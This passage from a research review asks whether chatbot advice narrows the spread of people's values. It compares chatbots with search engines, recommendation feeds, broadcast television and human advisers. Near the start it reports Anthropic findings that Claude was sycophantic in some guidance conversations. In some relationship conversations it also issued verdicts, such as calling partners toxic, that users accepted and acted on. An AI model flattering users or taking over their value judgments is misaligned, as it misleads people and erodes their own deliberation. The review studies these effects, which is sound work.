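None of this shows how many decisions the advice changed. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had also looked for help elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Whom they would have asked matters a great deal for convergence, because the chatbot could be replacing Ana's sister, whom few other people ask for advice, or Ana's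 own deliberation if she would have asked nobody.

Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the rates suggest that advice on relationships and spirituality, where differences in values are likely to matter, follows the user more closely than most advice does.

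### People who hand over the judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more extreme form of influence, in which users leave their value judgments to the chatbot. Their Anthropic-led study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They use Schwartz's definition of values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's own values were, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning conditions under which disempowerment could happen. A patient who defers to a good doctor creates the same potential but may come to no harm.

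For value judgments, the potential has four levels. At the lowest level, Claude helps the user work out what they care about. At the mild level, the user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values but makes the final decision. At the moderate level, the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person. At the severe level, the user systematically hands moral judgment over to Claude and might say they trust only its ethical guidance.

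One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. According to Anthropic's summary, the potential for distorted value judgments was severe in about 1 conversation in 2,100, moderate in about 1 in 210 and mild in about 1 in 70, or roughly 2% of conversations in total. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level.

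Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% for software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts the figure for relationships nearer 9.5%.)

Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them, and whether they had handled something correctly. They were rarely tricked into relying on its judgment. Claude sometimes replied by calling the partner toxic or manipulative and telling the user to leave. In the severe cases about romantic relationships, users generally accepted these verdicts without pushing back, and some ended relationships because of them.

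Little is known about what happened afterwards. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues detected no case of a user's value judgments becoming distorted in the 1.5 million conversations. This is weak reassurance, because their method could find such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose priorities had really changed might not see any harm.

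The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Conversations with signs of actual distortion in value judgments got below-average ratings, so the classifier evidently found some cases in this sample. Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, which may be a change in who gives ratings or in how freely people discuss their troubles.

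Handing over a judgment to a chatbot could make people more alike, but the two are distinct. In the illustrative model, handing over a judgment is the extreme case, where the chatbot ignores the user's view (s = 0) and the user adopts the advice completely (w = 1). If one person in 200 gave up their own priority and took on the population's average, the standard deviation would fall by only about a quarter of 1%. A slight influence on nearly everybody would narrow the spread far more, and a classifier designed to detect handed-over judgments would mostly miss it.

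The study also didn't measure whether Claude pushed different users towards the same values. The researchers produced the published summaries by grouping similar conversations, so the similarity within each group is partly a result of the method. This makes the summaries' many verdicts such as "you deserve better" weaker evidence of a lean towards self-protection.

### How Qiu and colleagues measured variety

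The most direct search for a loss of diversity in real use is Qiu and colleagues' analysis of chat logs, published alongside their lock-in model. They used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations. About 167,000 people had these conversations with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over roughly a year and agreed to share what they wrote.

A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "prenatal checkup" or "conspiracy theory", separating the user's from the chatbot's. A clustering program then arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

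To score the variety of a set of messages, they consider pairs of concepts drawn at random from it. For each pair, they find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number in that branch, the score is:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T)

In a hypothetical tree of a million concepts, if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, T/B is 1 and the score is 1. The score is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

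The formula is very sensitive to repetition. If 99 pairs in 100 are completely unrelated but the last is the same concept twice, the average of T/B rises to about 10,000 and the score falls to 0.33. A few users who keep typing the same thing can therefore make a whole population look much less varied.

### Where diversity fell and where it rose

Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model. Both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. The researchers suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but say this wouldn't explain why the difference is so large for value-laden concepts.

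Their main evidence concerns the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that if users' ideas shape each new version and each version reinforces those ideas, diversity should start to fall faster after a switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend in the trend on the date of a switch would point to the new version as the cause. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve before the date and another after it, then tests whether the slopes differ where the curves meet.

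On the main measure of diversity, the slope of the trend decreased at all three model switches that could be tested. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the test detects a change in slope, not a sudden fall in level. Other measures of diversity broadly agreed for two of the switches. For the third, to a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, the other value-laden measures showed no significant change, and one of them showed an upward change (p = 0.06).

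Diversity also rose with experience among light users, while it fell among heavy ones. Light users may have been discovering new things to do with a chatbot. People who found it less useful may also have stopped early, leaving a more adventurous group.

### Other explanations for the falls

Automated traffic is a problem for this analysis because some people used the free website to run their own software, which sent the same request thousands of times with small changes. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others. Putting these conversations back strengthened the evidence for both falling diversity and the effect of new versions, so automated traffic produces the same pattern they were looking for. A program that sent only 50 similar requests, or varied its opening words, would have passed the filter. Any such conversations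 left in the data are a more serious problem because the score is sensitive to repetition.

A changing mix of users could have the same effect. Chatterji and colleagues report that about 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically masculine names in the first few months after its release, compared with 48% by June 2025. WildChat's users may not have changed in the same way, but the year it covers falls within that period. Gradual change wouldn't bend the trend on a particular date, but a new version might attract many new visitors as soon as the website offers it.

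Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by following individual users among the most active 1% and controlling for time, language and how long each person had been using the site. Diversity was lower after version switches on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two (p = 0.035 and 0.030). Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. On the main measure, which drew on 181 people, p was 0.07.

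This check measures how varied one person's messages are, whereas the original question was how much people differ from one another. If Ana starts writing only about relationships and Ema only about work, each person's messages become less varied, even though the two now differ more from each other.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which also uses WildChat, found that Australian users increasingly turned to conversational, reflective and personal topics alongside their practical ones. A wider range of topics would normally raise diversity, so this change might help explain the rises in diversity but can't easily explain the falls.

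Even if new versions did cause the drops, they might not have done so through a feedback loop. A new version writes different replies, and people's next messages respond to those replies. If the new version brings up fewer side issues, users will mention fewer of them, whatever data the developers trained it on. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. They propose that AI companies run experiments, or that researchers use a browser extension to alter chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users.

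The largest limitation is that the method measures the concepts people mention rather than the values they hold. A person who writes in favour of abortion and one who writes against it both mention abortion, so the method treats them as alike. Ana and Ema could describe their dilemmas with the same concepts and still rank career and partner in opposite orders. Their conversations might not enter the main analysis, because a job offer isn't obviously about morality, politics or religion. WildChat is therefore evidence only about the range of subjects people raise, and that evidence is fairly uncertain.

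### Whole populations

None of these records links chatbot use to a narrower spread of values in a population. The closest population-level evidence is a 2024 paper by Yakura and colleagues, cited by Qiu and colleagues, which reports that language models have influenced how people speak. If people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary in speech, its influence extends beyond the texts they write with it. But people who start using the same words may still hold different values.

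Surveys that repeat the same questions about values every few years would be better evidence. Sample size limited the experiments, but a large national survey can include the roughly 2,000 people per group needed to detect a 6% narrowing. Attributing a change to chatbots would be much harder. Nearly half of adults' messages to ChatGPT came from people under 26, who also differ from older people in schooling and media use. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age would help, but people who choose to ask a chatbot about their lives may have had more similar values to begin with.

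A ban or a long outage could partly solve this, because it takes the chatbot away from people who didn't choose to give it up. Researchers could then check whether those people's values spread out again. If advice has only a temporary effect, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the spread should recover quickly. If the effect is permanent, the spread would stay narrow while the chatbot was unavailable, which would be easy to misread as a sign that the chatbot had never affected people's values. Many people would also switch to another chatbot, which might have much the same lean.

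GPT-4 was missing from WildChat's records from July to November 2023, and Qiu and colleagues included this gap as a control in their analysis of heavy users. Users' messages were more varied after the gap than before it on two of five measures, with no detectable difference on the other three. The gap was not much of a natural experiment, because users could still use GPT-3.5-turbo on the same website or pay OpenAI for GPT-4.

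## Comparison with search engines and recommendation feeds

In trials that compared chatbots with search engines, people who researched a public issue with a chatbot changed their views about as much as people who used a search engine. Web pages contain a wider range of claims than chatbots' answers, but it is unclear how much of that range an ordinary searcher sees. None of the trials covered personal decisions, such as whether to accept a job offer, and none tested whether people's values became more alike.

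### What reaches the user

A search engine ranks pages written by many people and leaves the reader to weigh them. If Ben searches for advice about the job offer, he might find a cost-of-living calculator, a columnist's opinion and a forum thread in which strangers disagree. A recommendation feed, such as a social network's home page, selects items for each person without needing a query, often based on what they have liked before. A chatbot weighs the considerations and writes one answer, which Ben can question.

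Each channel has features that could make people more alike and features that could separate them into camps.

| Channel | Favours convergence | Favours separation |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The same words bring up similar pages, and people trust the top results | People choose their own search terms and which pages to open |
| Feed | Popular items reach very large audiences | The selection follows each person's past choices |
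| Chatbot | Different people get similar answers | The answer can follow the user's wording, objections and stored history |

In the illustrative model, a feed probably follows the user most closely (a high s). If it offers people stronger versions of what they already like, s could exceed 1 and the spread of views would grow. With a search engine, s depends largely on what the user types. A chatbot's s may rise during a conversation, since its answers can move toward the user's view when the user argues back.

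### Search terms reflect people's beliefs

People can get different answers from a search engine even if it treats everyone identically, because they ask it different questions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When people wrote search terms on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, 9% to 34% of the terms were slanted, depending on the topic. The slant tended to match what the person already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

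The researchers then assigned slanted terms at random. People who googled "Nuclear energy is good" ended up with much more favourable views than people who googled "Nuclear energy is bad" (d = 1.39). In a separate experiment, people read ChatGPT's replies to the same two phrases, and the difference was smaller (d = 0.50). But for crime rates the difference was larger with ChatGPT (0.53 against 0.29), and for petrol prices the two differences were almost equal. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence of how strongly current models follow a slanted question.

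One of the experiments comes close to testing convergence. In it, 751 participants rated the health effects of caffeine, searched Google, and rated them again. Half used their own search terms, and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who began one point apart ended 0.64 points apart on average if they used their own terms, and 0.55 if they used the shared one. The difference between these gaps is 0.09, but it is given as 0.14 in the paper's significance test. Random variation in people's ratings would shrink both gaps, so only the difference between them is informative. It suggests that a shared question brings people slightly closer together, as the illustrative model predicts when s falls.

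Leung and Urminsky see this as an improvement, which is reasonable for factual questions such as whether caffeine is bad for you. They also found that participants rated a chatbot instructed to give several perspectives just as useful and relevant as one instructed to give the most relevant answer. This is mildly encouraging for advice that offers several perspectives, but the question was how age affects mental ability, and people may be less patient with such advice on personal questions, such as those about their own marriage.

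### Counting claims

The most detailed comparison of what search engines and chatbots offer is *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, since revised, by a team led from the University of Copenhagen. The researchers tested 27 models on 155 topics, including marriage, democracy, K-pop, and people and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected about 1.7 million answers. A language model split these into about 70 million claims, and another program grouped claims that meant the same thing.

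To score the variety of the claims, they used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. If p is the share of all claims that fall into a given group, the score is:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Suppose a chatbot makes four different claims about marriage. If each accounts for a quarter of what it writes, its score, the effective number of claims, is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, the score is about 2.6, which means the chatbot is as varied as one that makes 2.6 claims equally often.

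Samples of equal size would understate the diversity of a varied source, because it needs a larger sample before its rare claims appear. The researchers therefore cut the samples to the same estimated coverage, meaning how completely each sample captured the claims its source would produce.

For comparison, the researchers searched Google for the name of each topic and took the top 40 pages. Google scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5's score was therefore about 16% lower than Google's, but a University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and says that GPT-5's information was at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap may be larger than either figure, because the sample of web pages had much lower coverage than the samples from models, and a larger sample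 would probably have contained more new claims.

Most of the models gave far less varied answers than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues estimate an average score of about 940 for models answering from memory. Giving a model relevant passages from web pages (retrieval-augmented generation) raised this to about 1,600, still only around half of Google's score. Scores rose more for topics about the United States than for those about many other countries, and more where the web pages themselves were more varied. The researchers ran their searches from the US, which may explain part of the difference between countries.

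Newer models generally gave more varied responses than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. But larger models were less varied than smaller ones, with small models scoring 219 points higher than medium-sized ones and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so give a narrower range of responses. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, and they didn't test Claude or Gemini, so the 16% gap may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

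Automated checks also suggested that about 14% of ungrouped claims should have been grouped with others. This error makes a source look more varied than it is, and it would exaggerate Google's variety more than the chatbots' if web authors phrase the same fact in more ways than chatbots do.

The study's main limitation is that it measured claims, not values or what users read. Two chatbots could give a user different facts but the same recommendation. Hardly anyone reads all 40 search results, and if everyone opens only the first, the variety in the other 39 doesn't affect what they learn. A better comparison would weight each page by how often people read it.

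### What ranking does to readers

The order of search results can influence people much as a chatbot's lean can. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five randomised experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India, in which the search results favoured one candidate in an election. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, biased results could shift the voting preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes the 80% figure as the largest effect, found in some demographic groups.

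Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised it shifted further than those who didn't. Noticing may not have caused the larger shift, since people who read more closely may have been more likely to spot the bias and more exposed to its content.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested the effect of adding a direct-answer box to a biased search page. The number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.4 on average instead of 4.3. Opinions changed mostly because participants thought less of the other candidate. Without the box, their impression of that candidate fell from 7.1 to 4.4, while their impression of the favoured candidate hardly moved (from 7.1 to 6.9).

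Epstein's group reports that researchers have partly or fully replicated the effect many times, though some of that work is the group's own. The researchers chose the bias, so these experiments, like those with deliberately slanted chatbots, are a poor guide to what ordinary rankings do. In a real election, people also hear from friends, newspapers and the candidates. But *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, another paper in the series, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts, so a single session might understate the effect of a permanent bias.

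Search engines could therefore already produce a common shift, and could make choices more alike, without writing a word of advice.

### Whether feeds narrow or polarise

People usually worry that chatbots will make users' values more alike, whereas they worry that recommendation feeds will polarise them. A feed that gives each user more of what they already like could leave them in an echo chamber, where they rarely see opposing views. If so, showing people those views should reduce polarisation, but researchers who tested this got conflicting results.

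*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) reviews several experiments that changed which political content people saw online. In 2018, Bail and colleagues paid people to follow a Twitter bot that reposted messages from influential accounts on the other political side. People often cite this experiment as evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden opinions. In 2021, Levy encouraged people to subscribe to conservative or liberal news outlets on Facebook. Exposure to opposing news reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party. In another experiment, researchers paid people to make either Fox News or HuffPost their browser's home page and subscribe to matching Facebook pages, and found no significant effect on participants' feelings about the parties.

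The experiments' results may differ partly because they measured different things, and someone can come to dislike the other party less without changing their mind about taxes. The source of opposing views also seems to matter. In a survey experiment by Spitz and colleagues, opposing views from celebrities had no effect on participants' willingness to change their opinions, but those from experts made opinions on the issue more polarised.

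In these studies, researchers changed which accounts or news sources people followed, while the feed presumably kept ranking posts as before, so the results don't isolate the effect of the feed's own selection. An experiment that changed the ranking itself would be a better test. The studies are also at least five years old and concern party politics, which people may defend more fiercely than a preference for career over family.

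Unlike a feed, a chatbot lets people answer back. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot with an opposing view shifted people's opinions more than two other kinds of chatbot. It suggests that passively seeing opposing views, as in a feed, can deepen polarisation, while discussing them can make people reconsider. This might explain why opposing posts sometimes backfire and argumentative chatbots tend to persuade. But the participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas people using their own phones could close the chat.

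### Trials of chatbots against search engines

The best comparisons randomly assign people to one tool or the other. The largest such trial here comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the trial of personal advice. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others searched the internet.

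Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, and the difference between the tools was close to zero (0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13). This interval extends beyond both ends of the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the result does not show that the tools are equivalent. Still, any difference in the average effect is probably small.

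Political opinions are closer to the question of values. After researching a topic, participants agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was nearly the same whether they used a chatbot or searched the web, again with an estimated difference of 0.02 points. A common shift after using a chatbot therefore does not prove that the chatbot has an unusual lean. The chatbots and the web pages may have shared a bias, or the facts may have favoured some of the progressive statements.

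The researchers in the trial also measured what they called extremism and found no difference between the tools. But to measure it, they counted how often participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, which is a change of sides. The count doesn't measure whether participants' opinions became more extreme or more alike.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) ran a smaller trial with a newer model. They assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or GPT-5 mini to research a debated question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The outcomes were again very similar.

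| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Opinion unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Opinion strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Opinion weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Opinion reversed | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The trial had fewer than 100 people per tool, so it could have missed a modest difference. The topics were also old and familiar, which left participants less to learn from either tool. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found much the same in two survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but they did not differ substantially from people who used Google in how much they learned or how confident they were.

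Chatbots might still encourage people to look for confirmation of their views. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), participants asked more one-sided questions in a chat-style search than in an ordinary one. The paper's main measures of opinion don't show the greater polarisation it describes with the chat-style search. Attitudes didn't change significantly with any of the tools, and about 35% of the arguments in participants' essays supported their earlier view whichever tool they had used. The researchers suggest that the systems gave fairly balanced information even when the questions were one-sided.

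Yu and Karatoprak Ersen describe a set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, that did find a difference in people's knowledge, though not in their opinions. Those who learned from a language model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. They then gave shallower advice, which others were less likely to adopt. If that holds for personal problems, a friend who consulted a chatbot on Ana's behalf might have less influence on her than one who searched the web, and the chatbot's lean would then spread less easily from person to person.

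### When the search page includes an AI answer

The tools are also becoming harder to tell apart. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview. Overviews were more likely when searches were longer or phrased as questions, and requests for advice are often both.

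People opened a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one. The study was observational, so people may have clicked less because their questions were easier to answer, although the differences remained after the researchers controlled for the form of the search. The researchers collected the search pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Even without an overview, people didn't open a result on most visits, which is another reason to doubt that they benefit from all the variety that Wright and colleagues counted.

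AI summaries on search pages can change opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues, with a summary stressing benefits, a summary stressing harms, or no summary. Participants who saw a summary held attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation further in its direction than those who saw none, whether it stressed benefits or harms. Summaries about harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but the effects of summaries about benefits on those outcomes were too small to distinguish from chance. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes somewhat more than summaries in the middle.

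Participants didn't choose their own searches or open any pages, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. But a quarter of a standard deviation is a noticeable shift from a paragraph people didn't ask for, and a search engine could show the same paragraph to everyone who types a similar question.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering. As Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, their trial didn't include such chatbots, and most search engines now offer AI features. These features also make it harder to detect convergence with population surveys. People who say they never use a chatbot may read AI-written answers every time they use Google, so comparing them with chatbot users could show no difference even if AI advice had made both groups more alike.

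## Comparison with mass media and human peers

Television researchers also struggled to find people the new technology hadn't reached. By the 1970s nearly every American household had a set, and three networks supplied most of the programmes. Broadcasting is the clearest precedent for one source reaching a whole population, and it has existed long enough for its effects to show up in censuses and repeated surveys. The best studies show that television can change what people want and do. Their evidence that it makes people more alike is weaker, and some of it suggests that places became more similar while differences within them grew.

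### Gerbner's mainstream

The communication scholar George Gerbner thought that television influenced people mainly through the stories it repeated on every channel. He argued that people who watched for many hours a day gradually came to see the world as television portrayed it, a process he called cultivation. In *The "Mainstreaming" of America* (1980), Gerbner, Gross and colleagues argued that heavy viewing also draws groups that would otherwise differ towards a shared outlook.

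Researchers used surveys to compare the gaps between social groups among light and heavy television viewers. In a 1982 paper on politics, liberals and conservatives who watched a lot of television differed less than liberals and conservatives who watched little, mostly because the heavy-viewing liberals gave less liberal answers. If television caused this, it made the two groups' views converge.

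The surveys can't establish that television brought heavy viewers' views closer together. Heavy viewers tended to be older, poorer and less educated than light viewers, so the liberals and conservatives among them may have had more in common to begin with. In Toronto, Doob and Macdonald (1979) found that the link between viewing and fear of crime largely disappeared once they accounted for neighbourhood crime levels. Paul Hirsch (1980) reanalysed the American survey data that Gerbner's team had used. When he controlled for several background characteristics at once, most of the associations shrank to almost nothing, and people who never watched television were often more fearful than light viewers.

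Hirsch also objected that the theory had become too flexible. Besides mainstreaming, Gerbner's team proposed "resonance", the idea that television affects people most when it matches their own experience. Mainstreaming makes groups more alike and resonance can drive them apart, so together they can fit almost any result.

Morgan and Shanahan (1997) later reviewed two decades of studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09 between television viewing and beliefs that match what television shows, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Gerbner's defence was that light viewers live among heavy viewers and absorb the same culture second-hand, so comparing them understates the effect. That may be true, but then surveys of this kind could not settle the question, and researchers therefore needed to study places that television had not yet reached.

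### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied the gradual expansion across Brazil of Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all the country's soap operas. Its signal reached four of 3,659 local areas in 1970 and 3,147 by 1991. The evening soap operas attracted viewers from every social class. Among their main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one, while the average Brazilian woman had several.

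Some of this lean was probably accidental. According to the 2008 working paper by La Ferrara and colleagues, a typical plot followed four or five families, which writers kept small so the cast stayed manageable. The programmes did not discuss family planning. But several writers opposed the military government and deliberately used their plots to promote new ideas about freedom and the role of women.

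The researchers compared women in areas with and without the signal, allowing for permanent differences between areas and for the national fall in births. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the main result from the published article. Coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Coverage accounted for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

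The working paper gives good reasons to doubt that Globo simply expanded into areas where families were already shrinking. Politicians awarded broadcasting licences largely as favours, births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and the signal's future arrival did not predict current fertility. The programmes themselves seem to have mattered. Globo's main competitor, which relied on imported shows, had no detectable effect on births, and Globo's effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines.

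Parents also copied the characters' names. A current main character's name was among the twenty most popular for newborns in 33% of areas with the signal, compared with 8.5% of areas without it. There were only 47 areas without the signal, so 8.5% is about four areas, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The main result is a common shift towards smaller families. There are also signs of convergence, because the effect was larger in poorer and less educated households, which generally had more children. But Globo first reached the most developed parts of the country, where fertility was already lower, so its expansion could have widened the gap between regions for some years before the signal reached everyone. Chatbots could have a similar temporary effect if early adopters already hold values closer to those the chatbots' advice favours.

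The shift was small compared with existing differences. In the comparison between areas, coverage reduced the average number of births per woman by about 0.03, while the standard deviation across areas was 0.55. La Ferrara and colleagues did not report whether the spread of family sizes changed.

The effect appeared soon after the signal arrived and remained at a similar level for the ten years studied, much longer than any chatbot experiment has lasted. Viewers could watch Globo throughout that time, so the study shows that the influence did not wear off with continued exposure. It can't show whether people would have returned to their old preferences if the broadcasts had stopped. Rahman and colleagues found that participants did return to theirs one task after a single conversation with a chatbot.

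### Cable television in Indian villages

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, measured attitudes, which reflect values more directly than births do. They used a survey of women in 180 Indian communities, who were interviewed each year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of these communities during the survey. Popular cable programmes showed city life, including women who ran businesses and controlled money. Jensen and Oster compared how each woman's answers changed after cable arrived with how answers changed in other communities.

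After cable television arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions. According to Jensen and Oster's 2007 working paper, 45% to 70% of the difference between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years, and the effects were largest where attitudes to women had been worst. The illustrative model predicts this pattern when everyone hears the same message.

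The speed is surprising, because the average village had received cable only six or seven months before the interviewers returned. Women may have learned from television which answer sounds respectable and given it without changing their minds. Jensen and Oster acknowledge this possibility but point out that fertility also fell, and births are harder to misreport because an interviewer can see whether there is a baby in the house.

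Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results, but found that the average effect differed sharply by education. The survey asked about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife. After cable arrived, women with some education approved of beating in about 0.32 fewer situations. Among women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample, the reduction was only 0.06.

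Cable may have made villages more like cities while widening the differences among women within a village. Educated women were probably already less tolerant of violence, since Jensen and Oster compare the effect of cable to that of about five years of schooling. If so, cable moved them further from their uneducated neighbours. The fact that uneducated women watched less television doesn't fully explain this result, because 83% of those who had a set in a village with cable watched at least once a week.

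The result for violence also depends on how researchers score the answers. Jensen and Oster said one of the six questions concerned a bride's family failing to provide the expected jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the average reduction falls from 0.16 situations to 0.11 and is only marginally significant. If the outcome is whether a woman rejects beating in every situation, cable has no effect.

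Iversen and Palmer-Jones also argue that 21 villages are too few to detect modest effects reliably, which makes the significant results more likely to be flukes. Their calculations support caution about the size of the change, but don't show that television had no influence. The result for women's reported autonomy was more robust than the one for violence.

Even if the original figures are right, closing a gap between places may do little to reduce the spread of attitudes across a whole population. If the difference between villages and cities accounts for a tenth of the variance in attitudes, halving that difference would reduce the overall standard deviation by only about 4%, because most of the variation is between people who live in the same place.

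### What the programmes contained

Television moved people in Brazil and India towards smaller families and greater freedom for women, but a randomised trial in Burkina Faso suggests that the effect of mass media depends on what people hear. *The Media or the Message* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) describes the trial, in which 1,500 women received radios and eight of 16 local stations broadcast an intensive family planning campaign for two and a half years. In areas without the campaign, contraceptive use fell by 5.2 percentage points among women who received a radio, and their attitudes to gender became more conservative. In areas with the campaign, the use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points.

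The same device was therefore associated with opposite changes in different areas. Both results are barely significant (p = 0.039 and 0.046), so their exact size is uncertain, but random assignment makes them stronger causal evidence than the Brazilian or Indian comparisons. They also show how several broadcasters can maintain or create differences between communities, if their programmes differ more than chatbots' advice does.

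*The Impact of the Expansion of Commercial Television Coverage on Fertility*, a study of Indonesian districts, found that births fell, as they did in Brazil. Extending commercial television from 78% of the population to everyone reduced the birth rate by an estimated 6.2%. That seems too large, because if television affected only the 22% who gained access, their births would have to fall by about 28%, more than five times the Brazilian estimate. Television may have influenced people who didn't have access themselves, or the districts that gained coverage may have been changing in other ways.

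### How far people follow each other

Friends and relatives influence people less uniformly than a broadcaster does, but laboratory studies can measure their influence much more precisely. In a typical experiment, participants estimate something, such as the year of a historical event, then see someone else's answer and can revise their own. If Ben guesses 1850, sees 1900 and changes his answer to 1865, he has moved three tenths of the way to the other answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give their own opinion considerably more weight than the adviser's. Such studies often report an average uptake of around 0.3, the figure assumed in the illustrative model.

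An average uptake of 0.3 can result from very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's instead of settling somewhere in between. If the advice sits at the population's average and everyone moves three tenths of the way towards it, the standard deviation of their answers falls to 70% of its original value. If three people in ten adopt the advice completely and the other seven ignore it, average uptake is still 0.3, but the standard deviation falls only to 84%.

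People also tend to discount advice more when it is far from their own view (Yaniv, 2004). People with extreme views would then move less than the illustrative model assumes, and the spread of views would shrink more slowly. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of this research concerns questions with a correct answer, so it isn't a safe guide to advice about a partner or a career.

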